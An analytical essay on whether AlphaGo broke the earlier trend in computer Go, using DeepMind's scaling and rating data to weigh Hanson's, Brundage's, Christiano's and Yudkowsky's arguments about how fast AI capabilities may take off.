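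I think this test is too easy for his view to pass. According to the same article, papers that already have many citations are more likely to gain new ones. This could produce similar curves in every field even if the discoveries differed greatly in size. Hanson considered a related problem, that citations might reflect an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, but thought it unlikely. In the AI Impacts interview, he acknowledged that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" that citations don't capture. Finding that citations in machine learning are no lumpier than usual would therefore do little to confirm his view, although unusually lumpy citations would count against it. He also suggested comparing the values of patents, which would be closer to what he wants to measure.

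### What would change his mind

Hanson quotes a complaint Yudkowsky made on Sam Harris's podcast. Yudkowsky took Hanson to be saying that current systems are immature and narrow, and that things will change when they become general. Yudkowsky wanted to know "what changes your mind short of the world actually ending". If only broad systems can fairly test Hanson's view, the evidence might come too late to be useful.

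Someone had asked much the same question under the October 2017 reply. One commenter, who found Hanson's model more convincing than Yudkowsky's but was still uncertain, said two things would shift them towards Yudkowsky: a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and homogeneous, and long-run data showing that AI systems were becoming more capable without becoming more complex. They said AlphaGo Zero might belong to such a trend but was a single data point.

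They later explained how to tell a trend from a one-off gain. Researchers may have found a newly practical technology and started with its simplest applications, in which case further progress would require more subsystems and special cases, as in ordinary software. In a real trend towards simplicity, each new insight would let the system learn something people had been tuning by hand, at increasingly high levels of abstraction. AlphaGo Zero meets this test once, because it learned to evaluate positions without human games.

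Another commenter was unsure about takeoff speed but listed findings that would make a fast takeoff seem more likely, such as evidence that people differ in ability at economically important tasks mainly because of trial-and-error learning rather than what they draw from human culture, or that the speed of human thought is a major bottleneck in research. Both bear on the dispute over accumulated knowledge, though neither involves observing AI systems improve.

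Complexity is harder to measure than these proposals assume. One reader complained that "simple" and "complex" mean little without a standard of comparison, since AlphaGo Zero is simple next to a hand-built Go program but complex next to an ordinary convolutional network. The commenter who had proposed the two tests suggested the size of the compiled program as a crude measure. The result then depends on whether that size includes what a network has learned, because an untrained AlphaGo Zero network has a short description, while the trained one contains the results of millions of games. The trend towards simplicity is easy to find if the learned part is left out, but including it makes a trained network look more like the mass of detail that Hanson expects.

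A reader named Clemmensen used this distinction to argue against Hanson. Clemmensen suggested that even if every problem needs its own complex combination of tools, a system might learn to build the right one for each, perhaps with a method like AlphaGo Zero's. Hanson would then be right about complexity, but developers wouldn't have to create it by hand. Another reader replied that self-play requires simulation, and that Go is easy to simulate but even simple quantum systems, such as atoms, are not.

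Hanson's view is testable in principle, but he didn't say how large or how general the second of his "two big lumps" would have to be, or how soon it would have to follow the first. Kokotajlo, in a comment under Yudkowsky's post, suggests GPT-3 as a candidate, but without those criteria the two sides can disagree about whether it counts.

### Where Hanson stands now

By September 2019, Hanson was willing to call AlphaGo a lump. In the AI Impacts interview, he said that it fit the lumpiness of computer innovation over the previous 70 years, but not a picture in which all teams make equal progress at all times. Impressive demonstrations had also driven earlier AI booms. In the 1960s, people thought that a machine that could play chess could do anything, because they didn't appreciate the range of problems that other tasks involve.

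He also explained why lumpiness affects how urgent AI risk is. If AGI will arrive in a single lump that could come at any time, after an average wait of 200 years, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year. Hanson thought that was high enough to justify doing something now. If AGI requires many small steps, the total time is much more predictable, and he suggested it might vary by about 10%. For example, 100 independent steps with random waits averaging two years each would take 200 years on average, with a standard deviation of 20 years, so arrival next year would be practically impossible. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

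Language models don't seem to have changed Hanson's basic position. *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023) said that systems like ChatGPT had "spooked a great many" people. His later post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, apparently from 2025, uses "GPT" in the economists' sense of a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Such technologies took decades to have a large economic effect because firms had to reorganise and invest in complementary equipment. Hanson expects the same of AI. He still mentions a small risk from self-improving AI agents and suggests extra legal liability for cases that come close to it.

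Hanson can answer the problem of correlated jumps with his comparison to electricity. A general invention can improve a hundred tasks at once only if people can apply it to all of them at once, and historically each use has needed many smaller innovations. But this argument is about economic impact, while Yudkowsky's claim is about what one project's system can do. Hanson recommends watching GDP growth and workforce participation for signs that AI is having a huge effect. Those figures would change only after firms had started using AI, so they would give little warning if one project gained a large lead before selling much.

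## Brundage and Christiano: a predictable product of computing power and effort

Hanson could call AlphaGo a jump without changing his mind, because he expected narrow products to improve in jumps. Brundage questioned the size of the jump. Just before the match in Seoul, he pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that DeepMind had put far more computing power and effort into Go than anyone before it, and thought observers should allow for this before treating the win over Fan Hui as a breakthrough. He found AlphaGo impressive, but thought the context should "at least slightly" lower people's estimates of how large, sudden and significant the win was.

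The approach came from *Modeling progress in AI* (Brundage 2015), in which Brundage complained that theories of AI progress were rarely specific enough to test, and suggested ways to account for faster hardware, better algorithms and human effort. One idea was to keep separate records for different levels of resources, such as one for the best Go program that a small team can run on a small computer and another for the best that a large team can run on a big cluster. The first group to try a big cluster may set a new overall record without using its resources any better than earlier groups did. Brundage thought that comparing the largest AlphaGo with Crazy Stone confused these two records.

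### Hardware, data and effort

Brundage used DeepMind's scaling study to assess the effect of hardware. The study ran the same program on different numbers of chips. The smallest version used 48 CPUs, or ordinary processors, and one GPU, a graphics chip that runs neural networks quickly. It was rated about 2200 Elo, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and was rated well over 3000. More hardware alone therefore raised the program from amateur to professional strength. In a brief search, Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs.

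He was less certain about data. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games from the KGS server, which might have given it an advantage, but he hadn't checked what its rivals used. He said nobody could tell how much the human games mattered until DeepMind trained a program without them. DeepMind later did so with AlphaGo Zero, but that program made its own data by playing millions of games against itself, so adjusting for data became another adjustment for computing power.

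Brundage's third adjustment was for effort. He estimated that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's Go program. No other computer Go project had involved a similar effort, and he thought the closest comparisons were large projects such as Deep Blue and Watson, IBM's quiz-show machine. Some of the team, including David Silver and Aja Huang, also knew a lot about Go and computer Go, and this knowledge shaped the networks and the order of training. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing Atari algorithm to Go.

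Rival programs were improving too. Facebook's darkforest combined a neural network with tree search, and its best version had gained two or three dan in a few months to reach a solid 5 dan on KGS. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. DeepMind's published comparison used older programs. If Zen19X was one dan better than the Zen that DeepMind tested, AlphaGo's lead would shrink from about five dan to about four.

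Brundage thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of schedule, judging by reported performance. He was unsure whether it had departed from a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort, partly because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

### How much strength the extra hardware bought

The full results of the scaling study in Silver and colleagues support the hardware explanation less than its two endpoints do. All the versions compared had 2 seconds per move.

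| GPUs | CPUs | Elo | Elo gained per doubling of GPUs, from the row above |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 3079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 | 42 |

The gains are irregular, partly because the bigger versions also ran different numbers of searches in parallel. Adding a second GPU produced more than half of the total gain, 557 of 987 points. Between 2 and 280 GPUs, each doubling added about 60 points on average.

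The one-GPU version is also a poor baseline. Its 40 parallel search threads all had to wait for one chip to evaluate positions. A version with a single search thread and eight GPUs won 62% of its games against it, so the one-GPU version was probably short of GPU time. A second GPU is not "massive" computing power, but with two GPUs AlphaGo was already 809 points above Crazy Stone, or about three and a half dan. This comparison is rough, because Crazy Stone had 5 seconds per move.

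AlphaGo Fan used 176 GPUs and was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. Going from one machine with eight GPUs to the cluster accounts for 250 of those points, about one dan or a fifth of the lead. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, which puts hardware's share of progress between half and two thirds. Hardware's share of AlphaGo's lead was smaller by this count, which leaves out the contribution of the eight GPUs in the single machine.

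DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts switched off. On a single machine, tree search with fast rollouts and neither network rated 1457, well below Crazy Stone. Adding the policy network raised the rating to 2416, and then adding the value network raised it to 2890. The two networks therefore added 1,433 points on one machine, while going from 8 GPUs to 280 added 278.

These figures don't cleanly separate the contribution of the hardware from that of the networks, because the version without networks left the GPUs idle. GPUs were of no use to Crazy Stone, and deep networks take far more computation than the simple rules in older programs. The value of the GPUs and the value of the networks depended on each other, so there is no single correct share of the credit for hardware. The networks also weren't enough on their own. Without tree search, the policy network won only 8% of its games against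 Crazy Stone, although Brundage wrote that AlphaGo beat all existing tree-search programs even without tree search.

More computation per position could make the program worse. DeepMind tried evaluating every position in all eight rotations and reflections of the board and averaging the results. A large policy network using this method won 69% of games against AlphaGo's usual policy network when both played without search. When used in the search, it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of about 5, so the program could examine far fewer positions.

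Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's as a more direct test. Crazy Stone had 32 CPUs in DeepMind's tournament, so going to 1,920 would be nearly six doublings. If each doubling had added 60 points, as it did for AlphaGo, Crazy Stone would have reached about 2280 and stayed nearly 900 points behind AlphaGo. To catch up, it would have needed about 210 points per doubling.

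Such returns do occur in some programs. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and reports that doubling the number of simulations per move still added about 200 Elo to the finished program. But this program had strong networks to guide its simulations, and doubling the chips in a cluster helps less than doubling the simulations because coordination wastes some of the extra power. Crazy Stone would probably have gained less, though only the experiment could show this for certain.

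Facebook's darkforest also gives reason to doubt that hardware was the main difference. According to Brundage, its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine version of AlphaGo, but only 8 CPUs. It had a policy network and the hardware to run deep networks, yet it was still at 5 dan, slightly below Crazy Stone.

### Could more thinking time have beaten Lee Sedol?

Brundage also used the scaling study to make a forecast. He extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo from 2 seconds of computation per move to the equivalent of about 5 minutes, and got a rating of around 3500. He thought this might be enough to play at Lee Sedol's level without any improvement to the program.

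The projection assumes a fairly cautious gain from extra thinking time. Five minutes is 150 times as long as 2 seconds, or 7.2 doublings, so getting from 3168 to 3500 takes only 46 points per doubling, less than AlphaGo gained on average beyond its second GPU. But five minutes per move was a generous assumption. In Seoul each player had two hours of main time, or 96 seconds per move over 75 moves, although AlphaGo also searched during its opponent's turns. At 46 points per doubling, 96 seconds gives a rating of about 3425.

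So Brundage had good reason to think that a large part of the remaining distance to Lee Sedol needed no new idea. The match couldn't confirm this, because DeepMind enlarged and retrained the October program's networks as well as giving it more time, as Brundage had expected. He said that a win should raise people's confidence that deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, keeps improving with more hardware. This is different from concluding that AlphaGo was less impressive than it looked. If strength increases predictably with spending, the result in Go is less mysterious, but anyone with enough money can also build a much stronger program.

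### Less computation in play, more in training

DeepMind's later versions are a harder test for an explanation based on playing compute, the computation a program uses to choose its moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, give the chips and approximate rating of each version:

| Version | Chips used in play | Approximate Elo |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,100 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,700 |
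| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | over 5,000 |

During the Lee Sedol match, the press reported that AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, but DeepMind's 2017 account lists 48 TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks. The chips' power rating fell from more than 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee, and was far lower for the last two versions. Silver and Hassabis attribute the early reductions to better hardware and the more recent ones to better algorithms.

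Between Lee and Master, DeepMind cut the number of TPUs by a factor of twelve, or 3.6 halvings. At 60 points per halving, and if the chips were alike, this should have lowered the rating by about 215 points, but the rating rose by about 1,100. Christiano has pointed out that ratings based on games between related programs may exaggerate such gaps, but the direction isn't in doubt, since AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 with a twelfth as many chips.

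Playing compute therefore can't explain the improvement after March 2016, but training compute might, because it increased. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Fan in three stages, which took three weeks, a day and a week, each on 50 GPUs. The total was about 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the compute used to generate the 30 million games from which the value network learned.

Those games were cheap because they used no search, so each move took one evaluation by a policy network. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced only 4.9 million games, but it ran 1,600 simulations for every move. Assuming games of similar length and one network evaluation per simulation, generating AlphaGo Zero's games took

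$$\frac{4.9\ \text{million} \times 1600}{30\ \text{million}} \approx 260$$

times as many evaluations. The 40-day run that produced the strongest version used a larger network and must have taken much more again. This is only a rough count, but the difference is too large for the details to reverse it.

AlphaGo Zero's training was also exceptionally large for its time. OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, or roughly tenfold per year, between AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in image recognition, and AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI attributed this growth partly to better chips, but more to researchers finding ways to use many chips at once and being willing to pay for them. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that AlphaGo Zero's computation cost about $10 million, including earlier trial runs.

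Together, these figures suggest that DeepMind shifted computation from the match to training. A program can find a good move by searching longer, or by using a network that was trained better beforehand and searching less. AlphaGo Zero needed few chips during a game because DeepMind had already run an enormous number of searches to train it. Brundage's explanation still holds if "hardware" includes the hardware used for training, but the scaling study he relied on measured only hardware used in play.

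Training compute doesn't explain everything either. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its own searches, and without a method like this DeepMind might not have known how to turn so much extra computation into strength. Methods also kept improving: OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the computation. To separate the effects of method and computation, someone would have to give the 2015 training method as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had. DeepMind's control experiment with human games comes closest, but it compared ways of learning rather than amounts of computation.

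### Christiano's argument from investment

Brundage treated effort as something to adjust for in judging one result. Christiano made it part of a general theory about when technologies jump.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will probably build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy and military power. His "slow" takeoff would still be fast by historical standards. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

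No program had come close to beating a professional without a handicap the year before, so AlphaGo looks like a counterexample. In written discussions with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano replied that DeepMind could make so much progress in Go because there had been so little investment in playing it better. The first AlphaGo was a prototype, but its win didn't surprise him because more engineering had gone into it than into any earlier Go program. He accepted that the later versions were well ahead of the trend, by about ten years at his best guess.

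A simple model shows why investment should matter. Suppose each doubling of a project's resources adds $g$ points of performance. When a newcomer arrives with resources $R_{\text{new}}$ in a field where the best-funded project has had $R_{\text{old}}$, the extra resources alone produce a jump of

$$g \log_2 \frac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{old}}}.$$

Let $g$ be 100 points and the newcomer's budget $10 million. If the best earlier project cost $100,000, the jump is about 660 points. If rivals were already spending $5 million, the jump is 100 points. The newcomer has the same skill and budget in both cases, but in the second, rivals have left much less neglected opportunity to exploit.

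Christiano described this as a change from "innovation" to "industry". A new technology usually begins with a few people and tends to be too crude to matter much. At that stage, one clever project can improve it enormously. As it becomes useful, more people and money arrive, they try the obvious improvements, and progress becomes steadier. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was a sudden achievement, but aeroplanes didn't have much effect on the world until others had made them far better, and by then many people were working on them. So he expected big jumps to be rare, and rarer still in technologies that people care about a lot. He thought deep learning in 2021 was already scaling up like a typical industry.

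The atomic bomb was the most extreme exception to gradual progress that Christiano could think of, and even that came from a country that accounted for about a third of the world's munitions spending. He asked Yudkowsky for other examples of jumps with such large effects, and for predictions about AI that would distinguish their views before the end.

### Yudkowsky's reply: nineteen insights out of twenty

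Yudkowsky agreed that powerful AI would have precursors, but denied that a precursor with nearly all of the technology must have nearly all of the ability. If an AI depends on 20 critical insights, an earlier one might have 19 of them and still be far less than 95% as capable. AlphaGo was one of his examples. Most of the technology it used was old, including matrix multiplication and the basic parts of a neural network, but the little that DeepMind added was enough to break the trend in Go. He said one could list many gradual steps in the technology leading up to AlphaGo, but they wouldn't appear as gradual steps on a graph of playing strength.

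DeepMind's experiments with missing parts allow a partial check of this. AlphaGo without its value network lost 95% of its games to the full program, so it would be almost useless to someone who cared only about beating that program, as Yudkowsky suggests. But it won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone, and its rating was almost exactly halfway between those of Crazy Stone and the full single-machine AlphaGo. If another company had released it a year earlier, Go programs would have improved in two steps of about two dan each instead of one step of four.

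This supports Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version was possible and would already have been very good, but not his claim that someone would build it first, at least not in public. Darkforest had the same general design but was much weaker. The best precursors to AlphaGo were its own earlier versions inside DeepMind, so outsiders saw only the final step.

Yudkowsky also argued that an earlier version of a technology can fall short of the threshold that makes it useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these weren't machines that flew 80% slower. Nuclear piles existed before the first self-sustaining reaction in Chicago, but they didn't generate much power. Christiano answered that crossing such a threshold only starts the period in which a technology becomes important, since the first version is usually poor. Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently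 general AI would be different because it could act on its own without waiting for an industry to grow around it. AlphaGo's victory can't resolve this disagreement, because beating Lee Sedol was a clear threshold but crossing it had no such consequences.

They also disagreed about whether investment arrives in time. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's scenario could happen only if people were not working seriously on a problem whose solution would give them a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky saw no reason to rely on investors to see such an opportunity in advance. He thought financial markets had reacted late to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, even though huge numbers of people in those markets try to anticipate events. Far fewer people can fund a promising but unfamiliar approach to AI.

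### Does low investment explain the jump away?

AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity doesn't depend on the cause, so Go would still be several years ahead of its past trend if DeepMind got it there by spending more than anyone else. Adjusting for resources shows whether people had become better at turning a given amount of computation and effort into strength. That matters more for Yudkowsky's claim that a few insights can make an enormous difference. The unadjusted jump is enough for his claim about locality, since one project can pull ahead either because it has a better idea or because nobody else is willing to spend as much.

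Knowing the cause still helps people predict where the next jump will occur. If jumps come from neglect, they should be common in obscure tasks and rare in areas where many well-funded groups compete. Christiano's explanation is therefore more than an excuse, provided that observers can recognise neglect beforehand. In Go they could, because the small teams and modest computers were publicly known. Brundage also mentions that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year earlier generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress.

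Christiano didn't say how much investment a field would need before a jump counted against his view. Without such a threshold, people can always say after a jump that the field had been neglected. His argument would be better if it stated in advance, for a particular benchmark, how many people were working on it, how much computation they were using, and how large a jump his view still allowed at that level of investment.

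It would also have to specify what must be well funded. Google was already investing heavily in neural networks in 2015, but their use in Go was neglected. A well-funded field can contain a promising approach that hardly anyone has tried, and Yudkowsky thinks the important insight would come from such an approach. Total spending on AI is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could jump in this way.

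Christiano could reply that a neglected approach usually starts out worse than an established one that has had years of work. One example is Giraffe, a deep learning chess engine described in *performance trends in ai* (2017). Matthew Lai, later a member of the AlphaGo Zero team, created it at Imperial College London in 2015. Its rating was 2412, about the level of chess engines from the late 1990s. Giraffe was a much smaller project than AlphaGo, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition. A fairer test would apply a similar method with similar resources to chess and Go, and Christiano's theory predicts a smaller jump in chess. In 2021 he asked Yudkowsky what he expected the chess graph to look like. Yudkowsky guessed that it would rise faster for Deep Blue, level off, and then jump for DeepMind's programs, but said he had no strong view.

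Heavy investment may also make some jumps larger. Brundage thought that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one leap, because much more hardware would have been available. Yudkowsky made much the same point in his March 2016 post. In the simple model above, competition shrinks the jump that a rich newcomer can buy. It doesn't limit the jump that comes from discovering how to use existing chips much more effectively, and that jump is larger when there are more chips.

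So the investment argument is strongest if few such discoveries remain. Christiano thought this was increasingly true of deep learning, with new ideas worth about as much as a modest increase in model size. An idea's value can be measured by how long it would take to get the same benefit from growing budgets and better chips. OpenAI estimated that the changes between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero cut the training compute needed by a factor of eight. When the largest training runs were growing tenfold every year, that was worth about eleven months. Yudkowsky's view requires that somebody eventually find an idea worth many years.

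## How far above the earlier trend was AlphaGo?

How many years ahead of the earlier trend AlphaGo was depends on how fast earlier Go programs had been improving and how much stronger AlphaGo was than the best of them. Both numbers are uncertain, because people kept poor records of Go programs before about 2009 and DeepMind rated its strongest versions largely on games between its own programs. DeepMind also produced four versions in two years, and the answer is quite different for the one that beat Lee Sedol than for the last one.

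### One stone a year

The usual estimate of the earlier trend comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, where Grace concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. She published it in December 2013, so AlphaGo did not influence her estimate. The estimate is based on several sets of records of very different quality.

The oldest figures for the strength of the best Go programs are guesses by David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and by contributors to Sensei's Library, a Go wiki. Fotland warned that the early data are poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

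The Ing Challenge, part of a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, is slightly better evidence. Each year's winning program played young trainee professionals of about 6 dan on the European scale. The program got a large handicap, and the prize grew as the handicap shrank. Progress averaged slightly less than one stone a year but was very uneven. The record went from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point it didn't change for three years. Handicaps changed in steps of two stones, which explains some of this. Even so, a gain of four stones in one year is three years ahead of a one-stone trend, and Grace counted it as part of the field's ordinary, "jumpy" history.

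The best data start in 2009, when programs began to hold dan ranks on the KGS server. Zen19, a version of Zen, gained close to one dan a year from then until 2013. Its rank is fairly trustworthy because it played many people. But developers could run their programs on any machine and tended to use better ones for important tournaments, so the trend reflects improvements in both software and hardware. Grace thought each might account for about half of it.

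Not everyone who worked on computer Go remembers steady progress. Pascutto, in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, describes progress at "a snail's pace" until 2006, followed by jumps from tree search, neural networks and better reinforcement learning. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* also reports that progress had slowed by 2006. Processors were still doubling in speed every two years, but the best algorithms could hardly use the extra power. One stone a year may therefore be an average of a slow period and a fast one. Zen19's pace was close to that average, though, and its years are the best documented.

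### DeepMind's ratings

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* gives ratings for all four versions of AlphaGo from a tournament in which each program had 5 seconds per move: 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's network reached 3,055 without any search, by playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability. In DeepMind's 2016 tournament, Crazy Stone was 1,211 points below AlphaGo Fan, which puts it at about 1,930.

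A table in the Go forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* includes human players on this scale, with Fan Hui at around 3,000 and Lee Sedol, or the best human of the day, at around 3,600. It lists the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for three days and beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, at about 4,350.

### Christiano's calculation

Christiano estimated the size of the jump several times in September 2021, during a written discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress. His estimates mostly got bigger as the discussion went on.

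Christiano first measured the improvement in stones. Programs had reached 4 to 5 amateur dan in 2012. By his reading of DeepMind's chart, AlphaGo Fan was 4 to 5 stones stronger about four years later. At one stone a year, it should have been four stones stronger, so it was at most one stone ahead. Christiano attributed one stone to the larger computer it used during games, which leaves AlphaGo Fan roughly on trend. He thought its level was within one or two stones of the best humans, so beating them was "really just not a big discontinuity".

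But AlphaGo Fan was a prototype, and Christiano said that judging DeepMind's progress by it would be an underestimate. The final system was about eight stones stronger. (He calls it AlphaZero, but the chart he cites is from the AlphaGo Zero paper.) By his count, this put DeepMind 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend, and computing power explained about three of them. He estimated that DeepMind was six years ahead of schedule, then lowered this to five because he suspected that its rating method exaggerated the margin.

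Two and a half hours later he redid the sum in Elo. DeepMind's conversion is 230 points to a stone, and he took the old pace to be about 200 points a year. The final system was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, and five years had passed:

$$\frac{3200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years ahead.}$$

Christiano subtracted at least two years from this for the hardware used in play. He also thought that self-play overstates rating differences at the top of the scale. This left an estimate of seven to nine years. He later gave ten as his best guess, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

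His final answer of ten years doesn't quite follow from the earlier steps. It subtracts only one year from eleven, but he had just allowed at least two for hardware alone. He didn't explain the discrepancy, although he added that he had understated how much of the gap lay between AlphaGo Fan and Lee Sedol's level. His ten is best read as an overall judgement rather than a calculation.

The hardware deduction should cover only growth in computing power beyond the ordinary rate, because the old trend already includes the effect of computers steadily getting faster. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computation added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains as programs got stronger. Christiano's deduction of two years of progress equals 400 points, or about four doublings. It therefore implies that AlphaGo Zero had about sixteen times the playing compute that a Go program would normally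 have had by 2017.

### Most of the excess came after the first version

The table below applies the same method to each version separately. It uses Christiano's pace of 200 points a year and assumes that the best programs reached Crazy Stone's level in October 2012, which makes the whole period five years. It subtracts nothing for hardware or inflated ratings.

| Version | Date | Elo | Gain | Gain in years at the old pace | Years it took | Years ahead |
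|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crazy Stone's level | Oct 2012 | 1,930 | – | – | – | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | Oct 2015 | 3,144 | 1,214 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Mar 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | Jan 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All four | | | 3,255 | 16.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

AlphaGo Fan accounts for about three of the eleven years by which AlphaGo exceeded the earlier trend, or roughly none of them by Christiano's count in stones. The version that beat Lee Sedol was between five and six years ahead of the trend. AlphaGo Master added the most, ten months after the match in Seoul, when the debate about what AlphaGo meant was already well under way.

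The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 was the version closest to the earlier trend, so that match is a poor example of a sharp break from past progress. But the claim that AlphaGo was roughly on schedule holds only up to that date. Over the next two years it gained 2,041 points, which would have taken about ten years at the earlier pace.

### The choice of baseline

The table depends on treating Crazy Stone as a 2012 program, but DeepMind tested it in 2015 as one of the two strongest commercial programs. If Crazy Stone's strength was the state of the art in 2015 rather than 2012, AlphaGo Fan gained 1,214 points in less than a year and was at least five years ahead of the trend instead of three. AlphaGo Zero was then about 14 years ahead instead of 11.

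There is some reason to prefer the later date. Christiano has programs at 4 to 5 dan in 2012, and Crazy Stone and Zen were at 6 dan in 2015. That is one or two stones in three years, when the trend called for three, so Go programs seem to have fallen a little behind schedule just before AlphaGo arrived. (Against this, an experimental Zen with neural networks was already at 7 dan by January 2016, as Brundage pointed out.)

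Yudkowsky had doubts about the 2012 figure too, and wondered whether the claims of 5 dan had depended on narrow test conditions, such as particular time limits. He had reason to wonder, because *Computer Go* reports that Zen reached 5 dan on KGS in 2011 in games played at 15 seconds per move, on a cluster with 26 processor cores. Fast games tend to favour the machine. If Zen would have ranked lower at a slower pace, programs reached Crazy Stone's strength later than Christiano assumed, and AlphaGo's gain took less time.

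The estimate depends even more on the assumed pace of earlier progress than on the date. Christiano used 200 points a year without saying exactly where the figure came from. Grace's figure of one stone a year equals 230 points a year at DeepMind's conversion rate, which would put AlphaGo Zero 9.2 years ahead of the trend instead of 11.3. If programs had gained only 150 points a year, it would be almost 17 years ahead. The records from before 2015 are not precise enough to rule out either pace.

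### How far to trust the ratings of the later versions

On DeepMind's scale, AlphaGo Zero is 3,255 points above Crazy Stone. Taken literally, that means Crazy Stone should win about one game in 140 million, which is too rare to observe. DeepMind got the figure by linking programs together, so it depends on the results of all the programs between the two.

Such a chain works if a program that does better than A against B also does better than A against everyone else. This may not hold for programs that learn by playing themselves. A new version can get very good at exploiting its predecessor's specific mistakes, and win most of their games, without improving nearly as much against an opponent with different weaknesses. Several links of this kind would exaggerate the differences between programs at the top of the scale, which is Christiano's worry about self-play.

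In a direct match between the last two versions, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, which corresponds to a gap of 363 rating points, close to the 327-point gap in their ratings. So the scale describes games between these two programs well enough. But they had the same network architecture and much the same training method, so the match doesn't settle whether the scale is accurate for opponents that are less alike.

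Games against people are more useful here, because people differ from AlphaGo about as much as any available opponent does. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game, or a lead of about 510 points, would win 60 in a row less than once in twenty attempts. The results therefore support a lead of at least 500 points over those professionals. *truth from zero* (2017) gives AlphaGo Zero a lead of over 1,500 points over the best human, but most of that lead comes from games between machines.

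A cautious estimate on this basis puts the professionals at 3,600, AlphaGo Master 510 points above them and AlphaGo Zero another 327 above that. AlphaGo Zero's rating is then about 4,440 instead of 5,185, and its lead over Crazy Stone is about 2,500 points. At 200 points a year, that is 12.5 years of progress in five, which puts AlphaGo Zero 7.5 years ahead of the trend. The professionals were probably not all as strong as Lee Sedol, which would lower the figure a little. The 7.5-year estimate is within Christiano's range of seven to nine years, so rating inflation could plausibly account for a deduction of the size he made, but not for the whole jump.

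The handicap games are a separate check on AlphaGo Fan's rating. They put the single-machine version nearly five stones above Crazy Stone, while the two programs' Elo ratings imply a gap of about four. If anything, the ratings understate the difference at this level.

### Stones, Elo and measures picked in hindsight

Yudkowsky mainly objected to measuring Go strength in stones at all. In the discussion transcribed by Christiano and colleagues, he said that Elo was the obvious measure for Go, and asked what the graph of computer chess would look like in pawn handicaps. Someone who converts Elo into stones afterwards may have searched the past for a measure that makes a surprising event look predictable. He thought that going from a 5-dan amateur to a 9-dan professional was an enormous leap for four years.

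*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the same debate, illustrates the general point with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a minor paper, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Once researchers identify the right measure, they can draw an accurate graph on which both years look the same, but it comes too late to help anyone living through the second. The essay also calls AlphaGo a truly discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs, but doesn't quantify the improvement.

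Christiano had two replies. The first was that by "stone" he only meant the Elo difference that equals one stone among amateurs, so he was already using Elo under another name. The second was that the graph of Go progress wasn't made with hindsight, since it came from before AlphaGo. (He dates it to 2014, though Grace's report came out at the end of 2013.)

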